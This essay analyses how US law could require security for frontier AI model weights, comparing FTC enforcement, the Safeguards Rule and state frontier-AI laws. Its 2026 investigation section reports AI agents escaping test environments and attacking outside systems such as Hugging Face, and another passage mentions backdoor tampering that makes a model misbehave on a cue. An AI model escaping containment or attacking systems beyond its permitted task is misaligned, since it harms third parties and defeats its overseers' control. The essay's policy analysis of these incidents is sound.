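# Prescriptive Security Rules or Case-by-Case FTC Enforcement: Which Suits the Protection of Frontier AI Model Weights

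## Model weights and the ways the law can require security

The weights of an AI model are the numbers learned in training. Developers feed a model very large amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust these numbers to improve its predictions. The finished weights are saved as a file that contains almost everything the training produced. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. Anyone with a copy of a frontier developer's weights can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, which has started a debate in the United States about whether and how the law should require developers to protect the file.

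US law has two established ways of making a company protect data. A regulator can write the duties down in advance, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, did for financial firms in the Safeguards Rule. The FTC issued that rule in 2002 and made it far more specific in 2021. The FTC can also bring a case against a single company, arguing that its security broke its promises or was unreasonable. Some proposals for AI would instead have the developer write its own security plan and legally require it to follow that plan. The two older methods developed around customers' personal records, so it is not obvious how either would apply to model weights, which are a file of numbers that describes no customer.

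### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explained why it focused on the weight file. Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and unpublished techniques; RAND cites Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* for training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the file has to reproduce all of that to get the same model. A thief with the file needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, its structure before training, which the thief might be able to work out from the file. These prices are for models of 2023, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running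 it remains. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also from RAND, compare stolen weights with stolen research know-how. A training recipe is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas a weight file gives its holder a working model without further research.

The developer also cannot get stolen weights back. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers, but a developer has no equivalent step because the thief has a complete copy and runs it on their own machines. The closest analogy is with models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, notes that users can run these models on their own computers, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. NTIA sees some scope for legal takedown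 requests, since large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests work only if the host complies, and a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre would not. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

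Some features of the file make it easier to defend. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a password. The weights are also a single object that a company can keep on a few servers, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. But paying customers expect the model to be available online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply keep the file offline. If the developer has chosen to publish the weights, there is nothing left to secure.

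Developers already have commercial reasons to protect model weights, which are expensive assets. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) give the standard economic argument for legal requirements, which is that a company has too little reason to spend what prevention is worth when a breach would hurt outsiders more than the company. They add that developers are racing one another, and that their published security commitments are not legally binding and differ in their thresholds and controls. They also acknowledge that frontier AI, unlike nuclear power and the electricity grid, has little record of what goes wrong when private security fails, so the case for regulation rests heavily on a judgement about future risk.

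### Who might steal the weights

The protection a file needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their money, skill, infrastructure and existing access. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Each also has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which a system reaches when it can probably stop attackers of that class.

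| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop | Who they include |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones making untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
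| SL4 | OC4: leading cyber institutions, standard operations | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top cyber institutions, top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The security levels do not address employees as a threat until SL3, so a system can meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. The report lists 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software through bribery and extortion to a military takeover of the building, and strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another.

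RAND also drew up benchmark security measures for each level after interviewing about thirty experts in security and AI. It describes these as a calibration tool and explicitly not a standard or compliance regime, and the levels do not determine how much protection a given model needs. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed over details at SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about what SL4 and SL5 would require. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write requirements for that level, but this does not mean that developers can meet them. Legislators can therefore use the levels to describe attackers, but experts agree much less about the measures needed at the top of the scale, where the attackers include foreign states.

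### The FTC, Section 5 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

The FTC's general authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception and unfairness are separate violations, each with its own test.

Under the policy statement that the FTC sent to Congress (FTC, 1983), a company deceives when it makes a statement, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the matter is "material", meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. For example, an online storage company deceives customers if it tells them that it encrypts their files and it does not. The FTC presumes that an express claim of this kind is material, and it need not show that the claim actually fooled anyone. FTC (2016) restated the same test.

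A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. The FTC set out its unfairness policy in a December 1980 letter to two senators. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, summarises the test: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers do not outweigh it. For example, a shop that has promised nothing about security could be acting unfairly if it keeps customers' card numbers on a server that anyone can open and thieves use them to empty the customers' accounts. The customers had no way of knowing about the risk, and securing the server would have cost the shop almost nothing.

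In both tests, the injured or misled party is a consumer. That suits card numbers well but weights rather badly, because the people a stolen model might harm may never have dealt with the developer, and a claim about who can copy the weights may not matter to someone choosing a chatbot. How far the FTC could extend either test depends on its case law.

Congress went further for financial firms in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA), which required the FTC and other federal agencies to set standards for the administrative, technical and physical protection of customer information. The FTC responded with the Safeguards Rule, which took effect in May 2003 and applies to the financial institutions within the FTC's jurisdiction, mostly businesses other than banks.

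### Four ways to word a duty

Congress can order a regulator to require security without deciding what form the requirement should take. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards, and sorted their requirements into four types: prescriptive, outcome-based, risk-informed and hybrid. The differences are easiest to see when all four are applied to the same task, such as controlling who can copy the weight file.

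A prescriptive requirement specifies the security measure a company must use. For example, the law might prohibit copying the weights file until two authorised employees have approved the request with hardware security keys. An inspector can check compliance quickly, and there is little to dispute. The payment-card industry's standard works largely this way, which is practical because shops and payment processors handle similar data on similar systems. It still allows a company to use a different measure if it can show that the measure achieves the same objective.

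An outcome-based requirement specifies a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For model weights, it might require that no unauthorised person, inside or outside the company, be able to remove a copy from the developer's systems. One developer could rely on two-person approval, while another could install hardware that caps how fast data leaves the server, so that a file of several terabytes would take too long to steal. The federal programme for high-risk chemical plants, whose legal authority lapsed in 2023, set 18 standards of this type, and each plant wrote a security plan for the government to review. Mitch and colleagues warn that flexible wording gives companies room to underinvest, so a competent reviewer has to judge whether the chosen measures are good enough, and that judgement is partly subjective.

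Under a risk-informed requirement, the strictness of the duty depends on the threats the company faces. The developer would first assess who wants the weights and what they could do with them, then choose controls on copying to match. If the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the controls might have to withstand an intelligence service; for a much weaker model, it could be enough to stop criminals. RAND's security levels would suit a rule like this, since each is tied to a type of attacker. The method depends on the quality of the assessment. Smaller health-care providers, which must assess their own risks under federal health-privacy law, reported difficulty because they lacked in-house expertise. Frontier developers have plenty of expertise, but a company assessing the danger of its own model has a motive to understate it.

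Hybrid requirements combine these types. A statute could apply only to models above a certain level of capability (risk-informed), require two-person approval for every copy of the weights (prescriptive), and let each developer decide how to watch for disloyal staff (outcome-based). Several of the seven regimes combine types in similar ways.

Mitch and colleagues list access control under three of their four headings. Prescriptive rules spell it out, the chemical standards set it as an objective, and it is the strictly worded part of a hybrid. Knowing that a law requires access controls therefore gives a reader almost no information about what type of law it is. The study also cannot rank the types by results, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. Mitch and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the industry and the control, which is sensible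 but does not settle which type suits model weights.

### Promises, reasonableness and lists

Requiring security for model weights raises two separate questions, what standard a company has to meet and whether the regulator states that standard beforehand in general terms or applies it to one company at a time. Describing the choice as one between strict written rules and flexible case-by-case enforcement combines the two. It also obscures differences within the FTC's own casework, where the agency may enforce a company's promises, a standard of "reasonable" security, or a list of controls.

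The FTC can hold a company to its own promises about security. Suppose a developer's website states that only forty employees can copy the weights, when four hundred can. The FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers and mattered to them, but not that forty was the right number. If the developer had published nothing, the FTC would have no promise to enforce.

Reasonable security is an unspecific standard set from outside the company. It depends on the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size of the business and the cost of better tools. Here the developer has published nothing, and it keeps the weights on a server that every contractor can read. A regulator with authority over weights would argue that no careful company would leave such an asset exposed when the remedy costs so little. The argument might well succeed, but the developer learns exactly what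 the standard required only when someone applies it to the developer's own conduct.

A law can list the controls it requires, such as multifactor authentication (a login that takes a second proof of identity besides the password) for everyone who can reach the weights. A developer either has a listed control or does not, but one that has it may still be careless about everything the list leaves out.

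The 2002 Safeguards Rule was a written regulation with the force of law, but the standard it enforced was reasonableness. As FTC (2021) describes the original text, a financial institution had to maintain a written security programme with safeguards "appropriate to the size and complexity" of the firm, the nature of its activities and the sensitivity of its customer information. Those safeguards had to be "reasonably designed" to keep the information secure and confidential. The firm had to put one or more employees in charge, identify foreseeable risks, design and test safeguards against them, adjust the programme as circumstances changed, and choose service providers capable of maintaining safeguards. The Rule did not specify what to encrypt or which login method to use. Deciding whether a firm had complied would therefore have required much the same judgement as an unfairness case. The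 2021 amendments made the Rule considerably more like a list of specific requirements, though the FTC deliberately kept some of the old flexibility. FTC cases can also lead to specific requirements, since many end in a consent order, a settlement that binds one company to stated duties, usually for years.

The Safeguards Rule covers customer information held by financial institutions, which does not include model weights. Training models does not make a developer a financial institution, and a developer that qualified by selling financial services would have to protect its customers' records but not its weights. The Rule is still useful as a pattern for anyone drafting a law on weights. The FTC kept a loosely worded duty in place for almost two decades, then tightened it after taking public comments and holding a workshop with security experts on the proposed changes.

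## The case for judging each company's conduct: FTC enforcement

The FTC announced its fiftieth data-security settlement in January 2014, years before it rewrote the Safeguards Rule. Many of the companies it had pursued by then were retailers, hotel chains and software makers with no federal security rule specific to them. Section 5 applied to them, and they learned what it required largely by reading the agency's complaints against other companies. This method is attractive for protecting model weights because the authority already exists, covers most commercial companies and lets the FTC examine the security a company actually had. Two companies have fought the agency in federal appeals courts over whether companies can know in advance what "reasonable" security means, but most settle, as the web-hosting company GoDaddy did in 2025.

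### GoDaddy, from promise to consent order

GoDaddy hosts websites for about five million customers, many of them small businesses. According to the FTC's *GoDaddy Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2025), it had marketed its hosting as secure since at least 2015. Some of the marketing was vague, such as the phrase "award-winning security", which the blogger Dissent quotes in *FTC Finalizes Order with GoDaddy over Data Security Failures* (2025). GoDaddy made a more definite promise when it claimed to follow the Privacy Shield principles, under which US companies committed to taking reasonable measures to protect personal data from the European Union and Switzerland.

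The FTC alleged eight security failures by GoDaddy going back to 2018. The company did not keep track of its hardware and software, manage updates, assess the risks to its hosting service or use multifactor authentication. It kept inadequate logs of security events and had no software to actively detect threats in the logs it kept. It had not segmented its network to make it harder for an intruder in one part to reach the rest, and it did not secure connections to services that gave access to consumer data. Between 2019 and December 2022 intruders got in several times, stole confidential information and altered customers' websites, and some visitors to those sites ended up on malicious ones.

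The complaint had three counts. In one, the FTC called GoDaddy's security unfair and cited the breaches, the stolen information and the altered websites as the injury to consumers. In the other two, it called GoDaddy's claim of reasonable security and its Privacy Shield claim deceptive. The same eight failures served as evidence for all three counts. A company that advertises "reasonable" security has in effect turned the FTC's general standard into a promise to customers, so the agency can charge the same lapse as both unfair and deceptive.

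No judge heard any of this evidence. To settle, a company signs an agreement containing the order, usually without admitting the allegations, and the commissioners vote on whether to accept it. The FTC reported that they accepted GoDaddy's 5–0 in January 2025, though Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented on the Privacy Shield count. The agency then took public comments for 30 days, after which it could still have withdrawn. It received three, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes Order with GoDaddy Over Data Security Failures*, and the Commission, by then down to three members, unanimously approved the final order. National Law Review's *FTC Order with GoDaddy Finalized Over Lax Data Security* (2025) dates the approval to May 21. From that day the order legally bound only GoDaddy, and each violation of it can bring a civil penalty, whereas a first violation of Section 5 generally cannot.

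The order runs for 20 years. GoDaddy must not misrepresent its security and must maintain a documented security programme, with measures tailored to the failures in the complaint. An independent assessor reviews the programme at the start and then every two years. Senior executives certify compliance to the FTC annually, and the company must report further incidents. Some measures are concrete. *The FTC Accuses GoDaddy of Cybersecurity Failures Spanning Several Years*, by Thailand's computer-emergency team, ThaiCERT, lists multifactor authentication for everyone who accesses the systems, automated tools for monitoring incidents, and secure protocols for connections between programs.

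All of this came more than two years after the last intrusion in the complaint and about seven years after the alleged failures began. It was still useful for a web host, which had millions of continuing customers to protect. For a developer whose weights were stolen in the first intrusion, a good security programme would have come too late to protect that model, though it could have helped guard later ones.

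### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham Worldwide, a hotel group, three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that the hackers had taken the payment-card details of more than 619,000 guests and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. It said that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. The user name and password for one system, made by a company called Micros, were both "micros". Wyndham's privacy policy told customers that it used firewalls and encryption, but it had left out firewalls at points where its hotels' systems met the corporate network and the internet.

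Wyndham asked the trial court to dismiss the unfairness claim and, when that failed, appealed to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. It argued, among other things, that unfairness did not cover cybersecurity. Congress had passed separate data-security laws, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and Wyndham said Congress would have had little reason to pass them if the FTC already had the power to police cybersecurity. The court rejected this argument because the separate laws required the FTC to write regulations, which Section 5 does not, and spared it from proving some of what an unfairness case requires.

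Wyndham also argued that it had no fair notice of what the FTC required. It said the agency had to have made its cybersecurity standards known with "ascertainable certainty", the strict test that courts apply when an agency punishes someone under its own reading of a rule. But Wyndham had also insisted that the FTC had never issued a rule or decision on cybersecurity that deserved a court's deference. The judges reasoned that if no agency interpretation existed, they would read the statute themselves in the ordinary way, and Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute.

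The statute supplies a rough cost-benefit test. A company has to consider how likely its customers are to suffer harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, how large that harm would be, and what stronger security would cost. The judges conceded that some cases would be close, but held that the Constitution does not entitle a business to a law without close cases. They did not consider Wyndham's case close. The FTC alleged that the company had used no firewalls at critical points, had not encrypted certain customer files at all, and had failed to fix its security after each of two break-ins. The court also rejected Wyndham's warning that the FTC might next sue supermarkets for being sloppy about banana peels, replying that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

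The judges also thought that the FTC's published complaints from earlier cases, along with its 2007 guide for businesses, could have helped Wyndham to see the danger. They agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were of little use for this, because a company that signs one admits nothing and the terms concern its future conduct. This weakens a common defence of case-by-case enforcement, that the settlements add up to a body of law which other companies can follow. The complaints are more useful, but companies usually settle before anyone tests the allegations in them.

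Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable. Under the 20-year order, it agreed to protect card data and undergo annual audits against the payment-card industry's standard. The FTC had established that it could sue over unreasonable security, but it relied on the industry's standard to define reasonable security.

The Wyndham decision helps the FTC most against a company that omitted something basic. A frontier developer that let every contractor read the weight file would be in Wyndham's position. The FTC would have a harder case against a developer that had strong defences against criminals but lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Experts disagree about what should have stopped such an attack, and the Third Circuit did not decide close cases of this kind.

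### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small Georgia laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on a work computer and left a documents folder open to other LimeWire users. The folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of about 9,300 patients. In 2008 Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa told the FTC.

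The FTC brought the case in its own administrative court in 2013. The administrative law judge dismissed it two years later because the agency's lawyers had not shown that anyone had suffered harm or probably would. The commissioners reversed him in 2016. In their view, the exposure of medical information was itself a substantial injury, and a practice could be "likely" to cause injury when the possible harm was large, even if its probability was low. LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which suspended the order in November 2016 and doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. That doubt was preliminary and the court never settled the question, but it matters for model weights because the theft of a frontier model might be improbable in any given year and very damaging if it happened.

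In its final decision, in 2018, the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but still threw out the FTC's order. The order required LabMD to set up a comprehensive programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The judges said it told LabMD to overhaul its whole programme to meet an indeterminate standard, without telling it to stop any particular act. Breaking an FTC order can bring penalties and contempt proceedings, so the judges asked how a court would decide whether LabMD had broken this one. If an FTC expert testified that a reasonable programme must include a particular measure and LabMD's expert disagreed, nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. If the judge sided with the FTC and the agency later complained about another missing measure, the same dispute would arise again, and the court would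 in effect be managing LabMD's security.

The two decisions are compatible. Wyndham lost because a company can have fair notice that its conduct might be unreasonable without knowing exactly what the law requires. The Eleventh Circuit required the orders that the FTC issues afterwards to be specific. Its decision binds courts in only three states, but Section 5 lets a company appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A large company could therefore challenge a vague order in the Eleventh Circuit, so the FTC had good reason to stop writing vague orders for any company.

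### Orders that look like the Rule

In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the agency's response to the LabMD decision and a December 2018 FTC hearing on data security in a blog post, *New and improved FTC data security orders*. He pointed to seven orders from 2019 that followed a new pattern. Besides a general security programme, the orders listed safeguards aimed at the problems in the complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, systems for installing security updates, and encryption. Outside assessors had to support their conclusions with evidence, including sampling and interviews, instead of relying mainly on what management told them. The companies had to present their security programmes to their boards every year, and a senior officer had to certify compliance to the FTC.

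GoDaddy's order is of this kind. The FTC said that the programme the order required resembled those in its other cases, including a recent one against the hotel company Marriott. The order also overlaps with the 2021 Safeguards Rule, which requires a risk assessment, multifactor authentication and monitoring. It is stricter than the Rule in that it also requires the company to hire an independent assessor every two years and send the FTC an executive's certificate.

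An FTC case begins with a broad standard but ends with a list of requirements, which greatly weakens the contrast between flexible cases and rigid rules. Unlike a regulation, the list binds one company and is imposed after a failure. It also receives much less scrutiny. Dozens of people and organisations commented on the proposed Safeguards Rule, while three commented on GoDaddy's order. If many orders repeat the same terms, careful companies will treat them as a code, though only the accused companies helped negotiate it.

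### The case against the 2021 Rule

When the FTC's majority adopted the new Safeguards Rule, two commissioners dissented and argued in detail for keeping the older, looser approach. *Joint Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) quotes with approval the agency's earlier view that no single security programme fits every company. The dissent depends on several claims, some of which apply to model weights much better than others.

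The dissenters said that the agency had no data showing that the old Rule had failed. Some of the problems that led the FTC to propose the changes in 2019 had occurred at companies the Rule did not cover. The dissenters added that duties that suit a company accused of breaking the law may not suit everyone else. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter responded by citing Equifax, the credit bureau in the largest Safeguards case on record. The dissenters replied that one breach at a giant company proves little about an industry full of small ones. They also noted that Consumer Reports, which generally supported the changes, was not sure the new requirements would have prevented the alleged lapses at Equifax. The National Consumer Law Center thought they would have.

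Phillips and Wilson were right that the evidence was thin, but they had no better evidence for their own claim that the old Rule had "worked well for 20 years". The Rule did not require firms to report breaches to the FTC until 2024, so a lack of reported breaches could mean either that security was good or that firms had not disclosed them. The dissenters also wanted to wait for results from New York, whose financial regulator had adopted the rules that the FTC used as a model for its own. That regulator told the FTC that its rules had improved protection across the industry, but gave no figures.

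Their next objection was that specific requirements would pull staff away from real risks and into paperwork. They cited a late-2016 survey, reported by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, in which security chiefs said compliance took about 40 percent of their teams' time. At one firm, reconciling its programme with a new framework had delayed a tool for detecting attacks by three to six months. In the notice adopting the Rule, the majority answered that the Rule's elements left each firm enough flexibility to build a programme suited to its size, nature and complexity, and that firms could use the detail as guidance. The survey shows that compliance takes time, but it covers banks under many overlapping regulators, and some of the hours booked to compliance presumably improve security.

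A sharper complaint was that the Rule required a firm to assess its risks and then adopt certain controls whatever the assessment found. A firm might discover that its greatest risk was a careless supplier and still have to spend its money first on a listed control. The Rule's text partly supports the majority, since it presents the controls as ways of managing the risks that the firm has identified. For encryption and multifactor authentication, the firm's Qualified Individual, the person responsible for its security, may also approve a substitute in writing. Phillips and Wilson doubted that anyone would use this option. An official who approves a substitute may have to defend the decision after a breach, but would not get into trouble for following the list.

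The dissenters also feared that a list of required measures would become outdated. They cited a comment from Cisco, the network-equipment company, that multifactor authentication will one day stop being an appropriate baseline, but that a firm still using it could remain in full compliance. This seems to be their strongest point when applied to model weights, where the best defences against state attackers are still in dispute. The agency can amend a rule, but it took almost two decades to amend this one.

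On governance, they objected that the FTC was substituting its judgement for that of company managers by telling firms whom to put in charge and what to report to their boards. The agency had imposed such duties in exceptional settlements, notably with Facebook in 2019, but they saw no evidence in the record of widespread failure by senior managers. The majority gave some ground by dropping the proposed title of chief information security officer, requiring no particular qualification for the job and allowing firms to appoint an outside contractor. It still required a single responsible person, reasoning that shared responsibility leaves gaps.

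Their last objection was cost. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms inside the federal government, said that the FTC did not appear to understand the economic impact of its own proposal. Phillips and Wilson warned that small firms would lose business to larger ones better able to absorb the expense. The majority kept the 2019 proposal's exemption for firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers, which spares them several duties, including the written risk assessment and the annual report to the board. The dissenters called the exceptions helpful but insufficient, and pointed out that New York exempted many more firms from its most expensive provisions. Cost may be the most important argument in the dissent for a pawnbroker or a car dealer, but it has almost no force for frontier developers, who spend far more on a single training run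 than compliance would cost.

Phillips and Wilson defended a written rule in their dissent, the 2002 Safeguards Rule, and cited the FTC's cases under it against Equifax and others as proof of vigorous enforcement. They wanted a general written duty, with the agency judging each firm's performance, and a statute for anything more intrusive. Congress was considering several data-security bills at the time, and they argued that elected representatives should make such trade-offs, partly because agency rules can change back and forth with administrations. The majority agreed that Congress should legislate on data security. No counterpart to the 2002 Rule requires developers to protect model weights, so someone who accepts the whole dissent would still have reason to want a new, loosely worded law for weights.

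### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

The FTC is now using its case-by-case powers on frontier developers, though so far over what their models did rather than over theft of the models. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and attacked outside computer systems. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the risks such companies' technology poses to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the inquiry also covers METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents.

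On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The fullest description comes from a single unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). According to that source, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing broadly supports this account. It describes a demand covering consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*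 (Almazora, 2026).

The GoDaddy case suggests why the agency would want both marketing materials, which show what a company promised, and incident records, which show how its security performed. The reported list does not single out model weights, but its questions about security incidents and safeguards are broad enough to cover them. Almazora also reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic disclosed delaying pre-training of its next base model by over a month and using the time to improve its defences against weight theft. Anthropic made that statement to investors, so it falls under securities law. Under Section 5, it remains open to dispute whether security pledges about weights are statements to consumers at all, and whether the harm a theft might do to the public meets the unfairness test.

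On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies, whom the spokesperson did not name, had received similar demands. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that by November 4 the agency had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no date for the testimony. It also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. If the FTC can establish that the systems were following instructions, a developer will find it harder to argue that an attack by its agents was not an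 act or practice of the company.

State attorneys general have moved faster. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. In November California sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and cites a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attorney general argues that testing powerful models without adequate safeguards endangers companies and public bodies, and that the harm to the public may outweigh the benefit. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*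 reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. A regulator would have to make a claim similar to California's after a theft of weights, since many of the people at risk never bought anything from the developer. A win for the state would support that argument, but the FTC would still have to show injury to consumers under the federal test.

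## The case for binding security plans written by the developer

The FTC and California's attorney general are both pursuing AI developers under general laws on business conduct. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers, and all three address the security of model weights. These laws require the developer to write a security plan, publish it and follow it. They list the subjects the plan must cover, and the developer decides what to commit to on each one. This approach differs from both the FTC's case-by-case enforcement and the Safeguards Rule, which sets out a list of controls.

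Suppose a developer states in its plan that two senior employees approve every copy of the weights. No statute requires that control, and a competitor could choose a different one. But once the developer publishes the commitment, it breaks the law if an employee copies the weights without both approvals, even if nobody steals anything and no customer is harmed.

### Reasons to leave the drafting to the developer

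The main argument is that most of the people who know where the copies of a model are, which programs read them and which engineers need access work for its developer. Mitch and colleagues warn that a government regulator may lack the expertise to write security requirements for AI and keep them up to date. The regulator would also have little to copy from existing standards. When they compared 126 security measures from RAND's 2024 report on weights with such standards, including the payment-card industry's, they found several measures that no standard covered in detail, such as software that repeatedly tries to steal the weights to test the defences.

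Developers know their own systems but may not know how to keep out an intelligence service. Their published frameworks draw on a patchwork of standards, according to Mitch and colleagues, and some companies have asked the federal government for more uniform ones. In March 2025 Anthropic asked for technical standards for confidential computing, which keeps data in an isolated part of a chip while the chip processes it.

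Security methods also change quickly. Confidential computing was available in new AI chips in 2025, but nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and run a frontier model. A rule requiring it that year would have mandated a method untested at that scale, while a rule omitting it might have taken years to amend. A developer can revise its own plan in weeks, although it can weaken the plan just as quickly.

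A written plan also gives an enforcer something definite to check, unlike the order that the Eleventh Circuit threw out in the LabMD case. A regulator could enforce a promise of two-person approval with little more than the access logs. This advantage disappears if the plan is vague. A promise to maintain "appropriate access controls" would again leave a judge to choose between rival experts. A developer that faces penalties for breaking its commitments also has a good reason to word them loosely.

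Requiring plans can also appeal to legislators who have to act on limited evidence, because it lets them act early without picking the controls themselves. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted this warning in an analysis of the state's bill.

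Some developers also support the approach. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis of a national standard. This is not very surprising, since the largest companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. Legislators acknowledged this in the findings of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but said that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information.

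### What three states require for weights

California's law, SB 53, came first. Since January 2026, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has required each "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its response to safety incidents, and its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company.

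"Transfer" covers theft, and "modification" covers tampering, such as an employee secretly altering a model to misbehave on a certain cue. "Unreleased" is less clear, but it most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, because the laws use a different word, "deploy", for letting customers use a model. On that reading, the clause protects a model that millions of people use through a website, as long as the developer keeps the weights private. A narrower reading would cover only models that have not yet reached customers, leaving out most of a developer's commercial products. New York and Illinois also use the word without defining it.

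The clause sets no minimum strength for the practices. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the developer chooses which ones and how far to follow them. A company that promised only to keep the weights on a password-protected server, and did so, could fairly argue that it had complied.

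New York and Illinois define a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test makes sense for sparing small firms paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how valuable the weights are to a thief. A new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model without having to write a security plan. The California Legislature recognised a version of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), whose findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

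All three states also prohibit a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This fills a gap in the FTC's deception authority, because a state attorney general would not have to prove anything about consumers.

#### New York

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its clause on weights is worded the same as California's. But New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that publishes a non-compliant document or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The words "in detail" therefore give the state some basis for rejecting a plan that merely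 promises to follow industry best practice.

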